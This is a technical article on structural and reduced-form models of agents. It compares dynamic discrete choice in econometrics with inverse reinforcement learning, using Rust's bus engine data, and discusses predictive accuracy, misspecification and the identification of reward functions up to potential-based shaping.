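# Structural and reduced-form models of agents: predictive accuracy and the identification of goals

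## Two ways to model an agent

A model of an agent is a set of assumptions and equations that predicts what a person, a firm or a machine will do. A structural model derives the agent's actions from a goal, beliefs about what each action will lead to, and a rule that turns these into choices. A reduced-form model predicts actions directly from the circumstances, without specifying a goal. Economists have used both kinds since about 1950. Machine-learning researchers faced the same choice when they began to train robots and software on records of human behaviour.

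Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he could leave a bus's engine in or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, fitted a structural model to ten years of Zurcher's records. In the model, Zurcher minimises expected costs over time. Running costs, including whatever he thought a breakdown cost in lost goodwill, grow with the mileage on the engine, while a replacement costs a lump sum and resets the mileage to zero. Rust looked for the costs that would make the optimal plan match the records most closely. For the newer buses, estimated monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, more than twice the rate for an older model. That would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer engines some 57,600 miles sooner, although each replacement cost about a quarter more.

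A reduced-form model of Zurcher needs none of this. It sorts the records into 90 mileage brackets and uses the share of engines he replaced in each bracket as the forecast. Rust computed an equivalent model by letting the cost function take any shape. Each model's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what Zurcher did, so a perfect forecast would score zero. The table of shares scores −261.6, and the structural model, with running costs that rise linearly with mileage, scores −300.3.

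The table fits the records more closely than the structural model does, but only the structural model offers an explanation for them, in dollars. Which would predict better on new data, and can we learn from either what Zurcher wanted?

### The parts of a structural model

Economists and machine-learning researchers both describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a setting in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In the notation of Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it has these parts:

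- The state, s, is the situation in which the agent chooses. For Zurcher it is the mileage since the last replacement.
- The action, a, is what the agent does: keep or replace.
- The transition probability, p(s′|s,a), is the chance that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. In Rust's data a bus stayed in its 5,000-mile bracket in about 35 per cent of months, moved up one bracket in 64 per cent and moved up two in the rest.
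- The reward function, r(s,a), measures how much the agent values each action in each state. Economists call it utility. Zurcher's is the month's costs with a minus sign.
- The discount factor, β, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of next period's reward against this period's. An agent with β = 0 looks no further than the current month. Rust preferred 0.9999.
- The decision rule, π(a|s), is the probability of each action in each state. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy, a word that economists keep for taxes and regulations.

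In a structural model, p stands for the agent's beliefs. Most studies assume rational expectations, meaning that these beliefs match the real frequencies, because the analyst can then estimate p from the same records.

An agent who maximises perfectly in such a setting almost never has a reason to randomise. Zurcher's best plan would be a threshold: keep every engine below a certain mileage and replace every engine above it. His actual replacements ran from 82,400 miles to 387,300, which no single threshold can produce. The model therefore needs a choice rule that gives every action some chance. The usual one is the softmax, which economists know as the multinomial logit:

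π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

The sum over all available actions a′ makes the probabilities add up to one. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the immediate reward and everything the agent expects afterwards. The number σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose keeping an engine is worth 2 units more than replacing it. The agent then replaces it 2 per cent of the time with σ = 0.5, 12 per cent with σ = 1, and 38 per cent with σ = 4. As σ shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a perfect maximiser, and as σ grows, the two actions become almost equally likely.

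The soft Bellman equation supplies Q:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s′) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/σ)

The first sum runs over the possible next states and weights each by its probability. V(s′) is the value of arriving in state s′, and the sum inside it runs over the actions available there. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s′) would be the largest Q in that state. The soft version exceeds this by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Q appears on both sides of the equation, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that exactly one Q satisfies it and that repeated substitution converges to that Q from any starting guess. A reward function, together with beliefs, β and σ, thus fixes the decision rule, but many reward functions can produce the same rule.

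### One model in two fields

Economists call this way of inferring preferences from sequences of choices dynamic discrete choice (DDC), and Rust's bus study is its standard example. The machine-learning counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. IRL infers the reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning trains a machine to maximise a given reward. Rust had described the bus problem in much the same terms thirteen years earlier, in a footnote explaining that operations researchers derived a replacement strategy from an objective and that Rust was solving the "inverse" problem.

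Rawat and Rust also match the reduced-form methods of the two fields. Behavioural cloning uses recorded states and actions as labelled examples to train a model that predicts the action from the state. Like a reduced-form regression, it requires no assumption that the actions served any purpose.

| | Econometrics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: infers the reward function | Dynamic discrete choice | Maximum-entropy IRL |
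| Reduced-form: fits the decision rule alone | Reduced-form econometrics | Behavioural cloning |
| Main reason for inferring rewards | Predicting the effects of new policies | Training machines from demonstrations |
| Source of randomness in choices | Conditions the agent sees and the analyst does not | The agent's preference for varied choices |

The last row needs some explanation. In DDC the agent does not randomise. Every action carries an extra payoff each period, a "shock" that the agent sees and the analyst does not. Rust's examples are a failed component, which makes it expensive to keep an engine, and a workshop with no free service bay, which makes it expensive to replace one. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the action probabilities that the analyst sees take exactly the softmax form. In maximum-entropy IRL the agent does randomise,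 because each period's reward includes a bonus equal to σ times the entropy of the decision rule, a measure of how evenly the rule spreads its probability over the actions. Kang proves that the two accounts lead to the same Q and the same decision rule if the shocks average zero and the bonus has the matching scale, so an observer could not tell them apart from any record of states and actions, however long.

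The DDC and entropy models still imply different goals for the agent. If Zurcher replaced an engine at 90,000 miles, the DDC model implies he was right to do so, given something missing from the records. The entropy model implies he placed some value on randomizing his choices, though Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should. In an early Bayesian form of IRL, departures from the best action are mistakes. An economist adding up Zurcher's welfare would count the early replacement as a gain under the DDC model and a loss under the Bayesian one.

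### Two senses of "reduced form"

The term "reduced form" causes confusion. Haile's lecture slides, *Structural vs. Reduced Form* (2021), give the textbook definition, in which a reduced form expresses each outcome as a function of outside conditions and unobserved disturbances. In the classic example of a market, one equation relates the quantity that buyers demand to the price, another relates the price to the quantity that sellers supply, and each contains the other's outcome. The reduced form is the solution to this pair of equations, in which price and quantity each depend only on outside factors such as costs and tastes. In this sense, the softmax probabilities π(a|s) are the reduced form of a DDC model, and Rawat and Rust use the term this way.

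In the looser current sense, a reduced-form model is any statistical fit made without theory. Haile considers most present-day uses of the term wrong or incoherent, partly because an analyst without even a vague structural model in mind cannot know which variables belong on the right-hand side. Haile also uses "structural" broadly, for any feature of a process that stays the same under the change of interest, whether or not it is a preference. The objection is fair, but the loose usage is well established, and in both the strict and loose senses a reduced-form equation relates actions to circumstances without specifying a goal. Rust's linear cost function allows only certain curves of replacement against mileage, so the solved model is limited to those curves, while the table of shares can fit any pattern in the records.

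### What counts as predicting well

A simple count of correct forecasts is nearly useless for rare events. Zurcher replaced 60 engines in the 8,156 bus-months that Rust analysed, so a forecast of "keep" every time would have been right in 99.3 per cent of them. The log score, the sum of logarithms used for Zurcher above, distinguishes better between forecasts. A forecast of 90 per cent loses 0.1 points when it comes true, a forecast of 1 per cent loses 4.6, and a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. A single replacement rate for all mileages would score about −354 on Rust's data. The structural model scores 54 points higher with two fitted numbers, one for the replacement cost and one for the slope of running costs. The table of shares scores another 39 points higher with 90 fitted numbers.

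Some of those 39 points must be noise, because both scores come from the same records that set the models' numbers. Rust tested the straight-line cost function against the unrestricted one and could not reject it. Held-out accuracy, meaning success on unused data drawn from the same conditions, is the fairer comparison, and here it might well reverse the order. Few buses in the sample passed 300,000 miles, and in those brackets the table's replacement rate can be 0 or 1 depending on what happened to one bus. One replacement on a new bus, in a bracket where the table has a zero, would bring its log score to minus infinity. (Any sensible analyst would smooth the table first.)

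In an early application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Brian Ziebart and colleagues inferred the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Rawat and Rust report that the model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths in a holdout sample of new trips through the same city. This result is good evidence about the drivers' decision rule but much weaker evidence about their preferences.

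Counterfactual prediction is harder because it concerns behaviour under conditions that differ from those in the data. An example is predicting how many engines Zurcher would replace if they cost twice as much. Engine prices had hardly moved, so a regression of replacements on price would have had almost no price variation to use. Rust pointed out that the data would all sit in a small cluster around one price, and many different demand curves would pass through it. A structural model contains the price as a parameter, so the analyst can change it and solve the model again, but the answer depends on the model's assumptions. Rust computed demand curves for a far-sighted Zurcher and for one who considered only the current month. The two curves met at the actual parts cost of $4,343, but away from that point the short-sighted one responded much more strongly to price.

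Reduced-form models can also handle some counterfactuals. Haile limits these counterfactuals to changes that leave the mapping from circumstances to outcomes unchanged. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that changes in government policy tend to alter that mapping.

### When a latent variable is called "utility"

All of this assumes the structural model is roughly right. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, gives the example of a straight line fitted to a curve, where the best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data came from. More data of the same kind will not fix misspecification, which makes it different from overfitting, where a model fits noise because it has too little data.

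Rust's own model shows signs of it. The derivation requires the unobserved shocks to be independent from month to month, given the mileage. Rust tested this by checking whether last month's decision helped predict this month's. He found strong evidence against independence for the newer buses and for all the buses together, but not for the older ones.

Misspecification is especially a problem when the aim is to identify the agent's goal. A reward function is a latent variable, which the analyst has to infer from the observed data. Given enough data, maximising predictive accuracy will find the reward function if the model is well specified and only one reward function fits, but misspecification removes that guarantee. Steinhardt warns that "just because we call z 'the utility function' does not make it so", where z is the latent variable. The fitted quantity need not match the person's real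 preferences, which may not even have the form of a utility function.

Steinhardt's example is a shopper who likes cold drinks on warm days, in a dataset that omits the temperature. The fitted model might attribute the preference to another variable that correlates with the weather. Its estimates of the shopper's utilities might become less certain, or the estimates for each drink might move closer together, so that noise can explain why the shopper switches between drinks. Some mixture of these is likely in practice.

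As an example of the last effect, suppose the shopper chooses a cold drink on 95 per cent of warm days and 5 per cent of cool days, and that warm and cool days are equally common. Under the softmax with σ = 1, the cold drink is worth 2.9 units more than the hot one on a warm day and 2.9 less on a cool day. A model without temperature is fitted to an even split of choices, so it estimates the difference as zero. Its forecast of 50 per cent is correct on average, and no other model without temperature or a stand-in for it could predict better on new data from the same climate. But the model describes the shopper as indifferent, when the shopper has a strong preference on both warm and cool days. Its forecast would be wrong during a run of warm days, when the shopper would choose the cold drink 95 per cent of the time.

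Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred latent variable by how well it predicts behaviour across many conditions instead of one. To predict well, a model would then have to correctly infer every aspect of the utility function that affects behaviour in at least one of those conditions. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because analysts rarely observe the counterfactual conditions.

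In a simulation, researchers can check a learned reward function against the true one, because the programmer chooses the true one. *Bus engine replacement* (2026), part of the documentation for the software package econirl, reports such a test on 500 simulated buses. It compares each method's choice probabilities with the true ones and also measures regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the variant of maximum-entropy IRL that shares its equations with DDC, missed the true probabilities by 0.0075 on average and had a regret of 0.0007. A version that uses a neural network for the reward was nearly as close on the probabilities, at 0.0092, but had a regret of 3.3, in units where a new engine costs 2.

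## Why the structural model can predict worse

A model with the wrong rewards can predict well, as in the econirl simulation. A model with the right goal can also predict worse than a model with the wrong goal or no goal. This can happen for several reasons, and more data fixes only some of them.

### Decision rules that the model excludes

A table with an entry for every state can match any decision rule, whereas a misspecified structural model falls short however much data the analyst collects. The log score gives an exact measure of the shortfall. Suppose the agent follows the rule π and a model forecasts with the rule m. In any state, the model's expected log score is the score that π itself would earn, minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to m:

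D(π‖m) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / m(a|s) )

The sum runs over the actions. The divergence is zero if the two rules agree in that state and positive if they differ. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the general form of this identity. The true rule's score does not depend on the model, so the parameters with the highest expected log score are those with the smallest divergence, averaged over the states the agent visits. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that score best on the records, so as the data grow it converges to the allowed rule closest to the true rule by this measure. White (1982) set out the conditions for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, and warned that the estimates may not converge to the values the analyst cares about.

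For example, a short-sighted maintenance manager (β = 0) might replace 10 per cent of engines at low mileage, 10 per cent at medium mileage and 50 per cent at high mileage. Suppose a structural model correctly assumes that the manager weighs running costs against the price of an engine, but wrongly assumes that running costs rise linearly with mileage. Its closest fit has replacement rates of about 6, 18 and 46 per cent. If the three mileages are equally common, the average divergence is 0.015 a month. On a dataset the size of Rust's, the model would score about 120 points below a table with three entries.

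The analyst can remove the shortfall by leaving the reward function unrestricted. For any rule π that gives every action positive probability, the reward can be defined as r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s). Then Q = r solves the soft Bellman equation with V = 0 in every state, and the softmax returns π. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that IRL with rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the decision rule directly, for finite data as well as in the limit. Such a model fits as well as behavioural cloning because it is the same model, with the scaled logarithms of the observed frequencies labelled as "rewards".

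Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, call a model statistically misspecified if it cannot match the data, and econometrically misspecified if it is wrong about how the data relate to the quantity of interest. Removing the restrictions on the reward function fixes the first problem but can leave the second.

Many economists do not aim for the best log score. Andrews and colleagues reviewed 36 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that fitted models by matching averages in the data. In 22 of them, the model had more averages to match than parameters, and 14 of those 22 reported no results with the statistically efficient weights. Seven used weights the researchers chose themselves, often to favour the facts closest to their question. The weights affect only the precision of the estimates if the model is exactly right, but different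 weights lead to different answers if it is misspecified, and a researcher may reasonably accept a worse overall fit to get one important fact right.

### Too little data

Even a structural model with no false restrictions can lose to a simpler, false one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains this with a standard decomposition for forecasts of a number:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance of the fitted forecast

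No model can remove the noise. Bias comes from a wrong model, and variance comes from estimating the model's parameters from a limited sample. A true model has no bias, but it can have more variance than a false model with fewer parameters.

Suppose an outcome depends on several factors, one of which, x, has a small effect b and is uncorrelated with the rest. The noise has variance v, and there are n observations. A model that leaves x out incurs an extra squared error of b²·Var(x) on the average forecast. A model that includes x has to estimate b, and the estimate's variance of v/(n·Var(x)) adds v/n to the squared error. Leaving x out therefore gives better forecasts whenever

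b²·Var(x) < v/n

With b = 0.1 and both variances equal to 1, the break-even point is n = 100. At 50 observations, the true model's extra error is 0.02 and the false model's is 0.01. At 400, the true model's extra error falls to 0.0025, while the false model's remains 0.01.

Shmueli credits the general version, which covers any number of omitted factors, to Wu, Harris and McAuley's *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models* (2007). Omitting x worsens the simpler model's predictions only through the part of x that the included factors cannot reproduce. If x has a correlation of 0.9 with a factor already in the model, that part is 19 per cent of x's variance, and the break-even point rises from 100 observations to about 526. Wu and colleagues also point out that it is hard to decide which model to use, since the analyst does not know b. At the break-even point, a conventional 5 per cent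 significance test would detect the effect of x in only about one sample in six.

Now let x be something the agent really cares about. If Zurcher slightly preferred to keep engines in the newest-looking buses, a model that included this preference would describe his goals more accurately, but it could still forecast worse until the records were long enough. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan, who warned in 1991 against inferring that a model is "truer" because it predicts better.

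A similar rule of thumb applies to the log score. In large samples, each extra fitted number raises a model's score on the records used to fit it by about half a point through noise alone, and lowers its expected score on a fresh set of the same size by about as much. Rust's table of shares has 88 more fitted numbers than the structural model, so noise alone could give it a lead of about 44 points. The table's actual lead was 39. The rule is rough here because many mileage brackets contain no replacements, but the structural model would probably have scored better on fresh records from the same garage. Rust's test of the straight-line costs also supported the structural model, but White showed that standard tests of this kind are invalid if the wider model is also wrong, as it may have been for the newer buses.

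So restrictions can also help, if they are true or nearly true. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), showed this with two methods for sorting examples into two classes. Naive Bayes models how the inputs arise within each class, with the simplifying assumption that they are independent of one another, and then infers the class from that model. Logistic regression fits the probability of the class directly. Both draw the same kind of boundary, and with unlimited data logistic regression does at least as well.

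However, logistic regression can need a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. For naive Bayes, which estimates each parameter separately as a simple frequency or average, a number proportional to the logarithm of that number can be enough, provided that most inputs carry some information about the class. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 would then multiply the number of examples needed by 100 for logistic regression and by two for naive Bayes. Ng and Jordan compared the methods on 15 datasets. Naive Bayes typically predicted better with few examples, and logistic regression matched or overtook it as the number of examples grew. In a few cases, mostly very small datasets, naive Bayes remained more accurate throughout.

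*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to more than two classes and ran the comparison on image features from large vision networks. Naive Bayes approached its own best accuracy faster in every setting. With networks trained on labelled images, it was more accurate at first but was later overtaken.

The trade-off seen in these classifiers also arises in imitation learning, which does model agents. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) describes an experiment with two artificial experts. The first followed a simple softmax rule, and the second was a neural network that had learned to copy the first. SPOIL, an imitation method that uses known structure in the environment, imitated both well. Behavioural cloning, which had to search among all the rules a neural network could express, imitated the second expert much worse. The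 test favoured SPOIL because the environment was far simpler than the class of decision rules. Behavioural cloning could do better than SPOIL if the environment were complicated and the rule simple.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour combine the two kinds of error for IRL with reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. The model's total divergence from the truth is the distance to the nearest allowed rule plus an estimation error, and the upper bound on the estimation error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the model is misspecified. More demonstrations do not reduce the distance to the nearest allowed rule.

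### A goal that shows on one day in a hundred

Predictive scores add up over all the recorded actions, and most actions may reveal very little about the goal. Steinhardt and Evans, in a sequel to the essay with the cold drinks, describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. In one model, the person simply enjoys dull tasks and has a 0.99 probability of doing one each day. This model loses 0.01 points on each of the first 99 days and 4.61 on the last, for a total of −5.60.

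A model with the right goal can predict the change on day 100. But if it gives each observed action a probability of q, its total is 100 log q, which is lower than the rival model's −5.60 whenever q is less than about 0.946. With q = 0.94, it scores 4.54 points higher than the rival on the last day but 5.13 points lower over the other 99.

| Model | Probability of the observed action, days 1–99 | Day 100 | Total log score |
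|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys dull tasks | 0.99 | 0.01 | −5.60 |
| Right goal, q = 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −4.08 |
| Right goal, q = 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −6.19 |
| Right goal, cheap delay | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.63 | −47.3 |

The last row shows how easily q can fall too low. Suppose that the goal is worth 1,000 times σ, that β is 0.999 per day, and that work and rest are equally pleasant. A day's rest then has no cost except a day's delay. The soft Bellman equation gives work a probability of only 61 to 63 per cent each day, because the person can always carry on tomorrow. The model has the right goal and an ordinary choice rule, and it trails the wrong model by 42 points because the person works more steadily than the softmax predicts. (Procrastination breaks the same rule in the opposite direction.)

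If the records covered only this one project, the analyst could shrink σ until the model predicted every action with near certainty, and the model with the right goal would score best. But analysts often estimate a single σ from many kinds of choice or from many people, and the value that fits someone's choice of lunch may be far too large for a career plan. More records of the same kind would not help, because a model that loses 0.59 points on one such project loses 590 on a thousand.

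The deciding day may also be missing from the data. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most behavioural records are short snapshots of many different people. If each snapshot covered ten consecutive days of the hundred, 90 of the 91 possible snapshots would contain only dull work. Some internet companies follow the same people for years, but only online. Their logs might include a student reading course notes most days but omit the exam and the internship that followed.

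The wrong model fails as soon as a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the dull tasks. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the accuracy of the predictions most closely tied to the reward function. With q = 0.94, it would be enough to give day 100 1.25 times the weight of any other day. In the case where delay does little harm, day 100 would need more than 11 times the weight. Either way, the analyst has to know in advance which day matters, which requires some idea of the goal.

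### Errors in the other inputs

A table can forecast Zurcher's next decision from the engine's mileage alone. A structural model also has to specify how fast the mileage grows, how heavily he discounts the future and what options he has. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the usual trade-off of IRL, in which it can generalise better than behavioural cloning but generally needs more computation and a model of the environment, or at least access to it. If the growth rate of the mileage is wrong, the forecast can be wrong even when the costs are correct.

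With some kinds of data, the analyst also has to infer the actions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a film of two pilots, in which a nudge of the controls or a nod to the co-pilot may be a decision. Using software to label the actions adds assumptions about what counts as an action. A pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may not be expressing any preference.

Computation is another source of error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the environment is partly random, choosing the reward function by maximum likelihood is in general a non-convex problem, so a search can stop at a reward function that does not maximize the likelihood. The min-max version of IRL, which underlies maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids this difficulty.

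To forecast future behaviour, an analyst also has to forecast the model's inputs. Researchers who forecast school choices in Boston, for instance, had to predict who would apply as well as which schools families would want. Suppose behaviour depends on an input z, such as a price, and a structural model has the size of the effect, c, exactly right. If the analyst's forecast of z has a mean squared error of E, this error adds c²E to the mean squared error of the behavioural forecast. A reduced-form model that ignores z and predicts average behaviour instead adds c²·Var(z). The structural model therefore predicts worse when E is larger than Var(z), even though it describes the agent correctly.

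An analyst can check whether wrong inputs caused the failed forecast by rerunning the structural model with the inputs that actually occurred. If the new forecast is accurate, the original failure was not evidence against the inferred goal.

### Would finer predictions favour the right goal?

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Real records contain more than a daily mark of dull or not dull, and the way someone does a dull task may show what it is for. A student preparing for an exam might work through the syllabus in order, practise on past papers and stop on the day of the exam. Someone who just enjoys studying would have less reason to do any of this. A model with the right goal could predict these details and regain the accuracy it had lost.

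The numbers above give a rough idea of how much detail would be needed. Each detail to which the right model gives twice the probability its rival does improves its relative score by log 2, or 0.69 points. With q = 0.94, one such detail would be enough. The model with a low penalty for delay would need about 60 in a hundred days. So the objection is sound if the records are detailed and the rest of the model is nearly right. It also depends on the rival being crude, because a reduced-form model with access to the same details could learn that people who open one past paper tend to open another, and that they stop in June, without representing the exam as a goal.

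Steinhardt and Evans reply to the objection with a precedent from language modelling. In the period they describe, the models with the best log scores treated text as a simple sequence. An n-gram model, for example, predicts the next word from the few words before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurs. Models built on parse trees, which represent how phrases contain other phrases, did worse or never caught on, even though linguists hold that sentences have this nested structure. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the tree matters only in uncommon sentences, such as those with long or nested dependencies, which contribute little to the average score.

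In 2016, Chris Dyer and colleagues built a neural network that generated sentences as trees. On a corpus of about a million words, it predicted better than a comparable network that treated them as sequences of words. The corpus was small by the field's standards, and Ng and Jordan's result suggests that correct structure should help in small samples. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have no built-in grammar, but after training on far more text they predicted much better than both the n-gram and the parse-tree models.

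They also learned a good deal of grammar. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning showed that a simple linear transformation of such a network's internal states recovers much of a sentence's parse tree. So sentence structure did help with prediction, once there was enough text for the uncommon cases to add up. But the unrestricted models used it most effectively, and no one could have discovered the trees from their log scores alone. If human behaviour is like language in this respect, a large enough reduced-form model might predict people well partly because it has learned something about their goals, but researchers would still need other evidence to identify those goals.

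## Different goals that produce the same behaviour

Suppose the analyst knows that the agent follows the softmax rule, knows its beliefs and discount factor, and has enough records to estimate the decision rule π exactly. No model could then predict the agent better under existing conditions. The analyst still cannot tell what the agent wants, because many reward functions lead to exactly the same π.

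### What choice probabilities reveal

Under the softmax, the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference between the values of the two actions:

σ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller built an estimation method on this relation in 1993. If an agent picks a nine times as often as b, then a is worth 2.2σ more than b. Adding 100 to both values would leave the ratio unchanged, so the level of Q in each state remains unknown. The ratio also doesn't determine how much of Q is reward the agent gets now and how much is reward it expects later.

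*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that a model with A actions and X states has A·X unknown rewards but only (A − 1)·X independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. X of the rewards are therefore free. Rust's bus model, with 90 mileage brackets and two actions, has 180 rewards but only 90 replacement rates. Another decade of records would make the estimates of those rates more precise, but it would not reduce the number of free rewards.

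The scale of the rewards is unknown too, because doubling both the rewards and σ leaves every probability the same. Analysts therefore usually set σ to 1 and measure rewards in units of σ, as in the rest of this section.

### A reward function that always fits

The previous section gave a reward function that reproduces any decision rule in which every action has some chance. With σ = 1 it is:

r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s)

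It makes every state worth zero, so the agent has no future value to consider and chooses on immediate reward alone.

Applied to Zurcher, the formula implies odd motives. In a mileage bracket where he replaced 1 per cent of engines, keeping an engine has a reward of −0.01 and replacing it a reward of −4.6. Where he replaced 5 per cent, the rewards are −0.05 and −3.0. A worn engine would then cost almost nothing to run, and Zurcher's dislike of replacing an engine would weaken as its mileage rises. Every state has a value of zero, so a new engine would be worth no more to him than an old one.

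Comparing forecasts with behaviour in the same garage could not expose the error. The reward function gives the right probability for every choice, so it has the best possible expected log score on new records as well as old ones. A machine trained to maximise it there, with the usual entropy bonus, would make each choice with the same probability as Zurcher. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones if the purpose of IRL is imitation, but they must be if the purpose is to understand the demonstrator.

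The formula also contains no discount factor, β. It fits equally well whether the agent looks one month ahead or fifty years, so the analyst cannot infer β from choices without restricting the reward function. Rust's preference for β = 0.9999 over β = 0 had to depend on the shape he assumed for running costs.

### Moving rewards along the path

The log π reward belongs to a larger family. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward function:

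r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

The expectation is over the next state s′, given s and a. The agent receives the discounted value of h on entering a state and loses h on leaving it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this transformation, now called potential-based shaping, for agents that maximise perfectly. They were interested in training, where engineers often add intermediate rewards to help a machine learn, and these can teach it the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. With potential-based shaping, the cyclist would have lost the gain each time it turned round. Ng and colleagues proved that such shaping never changes which behaviour is best, and that any other added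 reward can change it in some environment.

The proof for a softmax agent takes two lines. Suppose Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r. Subtract h(s) from both, and the results solve the equation for r_h:

r_h(s,a) + β·E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = r(s,a) + β·E[V(s′)] − h(s) = Q(s,a) − h(s)

Every action in state s loses the same amount, h(s), so the differences between actions stay the same, and so do the probabilities.

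The converse also holds: two reward functions that produce the same π can differ only by shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in economics and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For any softmax agent, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If r and r′ lead to the same π, with state values V and V′, then

r(s,a) + β·E[V(s′)] − V(s) = r′(s,a) + β·E[V′(s′)] − V′(s)

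Rearranging shows that r′ is a shaped version of r, with h = V − V′. For the log π reward, V′ is zero, so h is the true value function V. This reward gives the agent all the future value of an action at the moment it chooses that action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, and add that rewards in situations the agent never enters can take any value.

A small example shows why the difference matters. An agent with β = 1 and σ = 1 chooses once between two actions. Action a leads to a room with a single exit, and leaving by it gives a reward of 1. Action b leads to no reward. Q is 1 for a and 0 for b, so the agent chooses a with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.731. If h is 1 in the room and 0 everywhere else, the shaped reward is 1 for choosing a and 0 for leaving by the exit.

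| | True reward | Shaped reward | log π reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a | 0 | 1 | −0.31 |
| Choosing b | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Leaving by the exit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of a | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Probability of a if it leads to a dead end | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The three reward functions are observationally equivalent as long as the building doesn't change. The true one describes an agent that wants what lies beyond the room, while the shaped one describes an agent that likes action a for its own sake. If someone bricks up the exit and tells the agent, the first agent becomes indifferent and the second behaves as before. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that a learned reward function is reliable for every small change in the transition probabilities only if it matches the true one up to a constant.

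Noisy choices limit the ambiguity about the reward to shaping and scale. A perfect maximiser's choices leave more ambiguity, because it would choose action a every time whether the reward at the exit was 1 or 1,000, and any behaviour would be optimal if the reward were zero everywhere.

### What analysts add to the data

Since X rewards are undetermined, the analyst needs X further assumptions. The classic choice is to assume the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. For instance, the analyst might assume that a shopper who buys nothing gets a reward of zero. Magnac and Thesmar proved that fixing the anchor's reward is enough, and Kang gives the argument in three steps. Here a₀ denotes the anchor and r₀(s) its assumed reward.

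1. The softmax gives V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s).
2. Replacing Q(s,a₀) with its definition gives V(s) = r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s) + β·E[V(s′)], where the expectation assumes the agent takes the anchor action. Only V is unknown here, and repeated substitution finds the one V that fits.
3. The log-ratios then give Q for every other action, and subtracting β·E[V(s′)] from each Q leaves its reward.

In the example, leaving is the only action in the room, so it has to be the anchor there. An analyst who assumes that leaving gives a reward of 1 recovers the true reward function. An analyst who assumes that it gives no reward finds that V is zero in the room and concludes that the agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing a. Both analysts predict that the agent chooses a with probability 0.731.

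The anchor does not limit the behaviour that the model can fit, so Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction. But anyone who interprets the result as the agent's goal, or uses it to predict behaviour after the exit closes, is assuming that the anchor is true of the agent.

Rust instead assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage, which removes 89 unknowns, and that running costs are zero at zero mileage, which removes the ninetieth. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that the first assumption could fail if the garage can sell old engines, because their resale value may depend on mileage. If this value drops fastest when an engine is nearly new, Zurcher loses more resale value by keeping a young engine for another month than by keeping an old one. Rust's model would include that loss in running costs, so its estimate of running costs would rise too slowly with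 mileage, even though the model would fit the data just as well.

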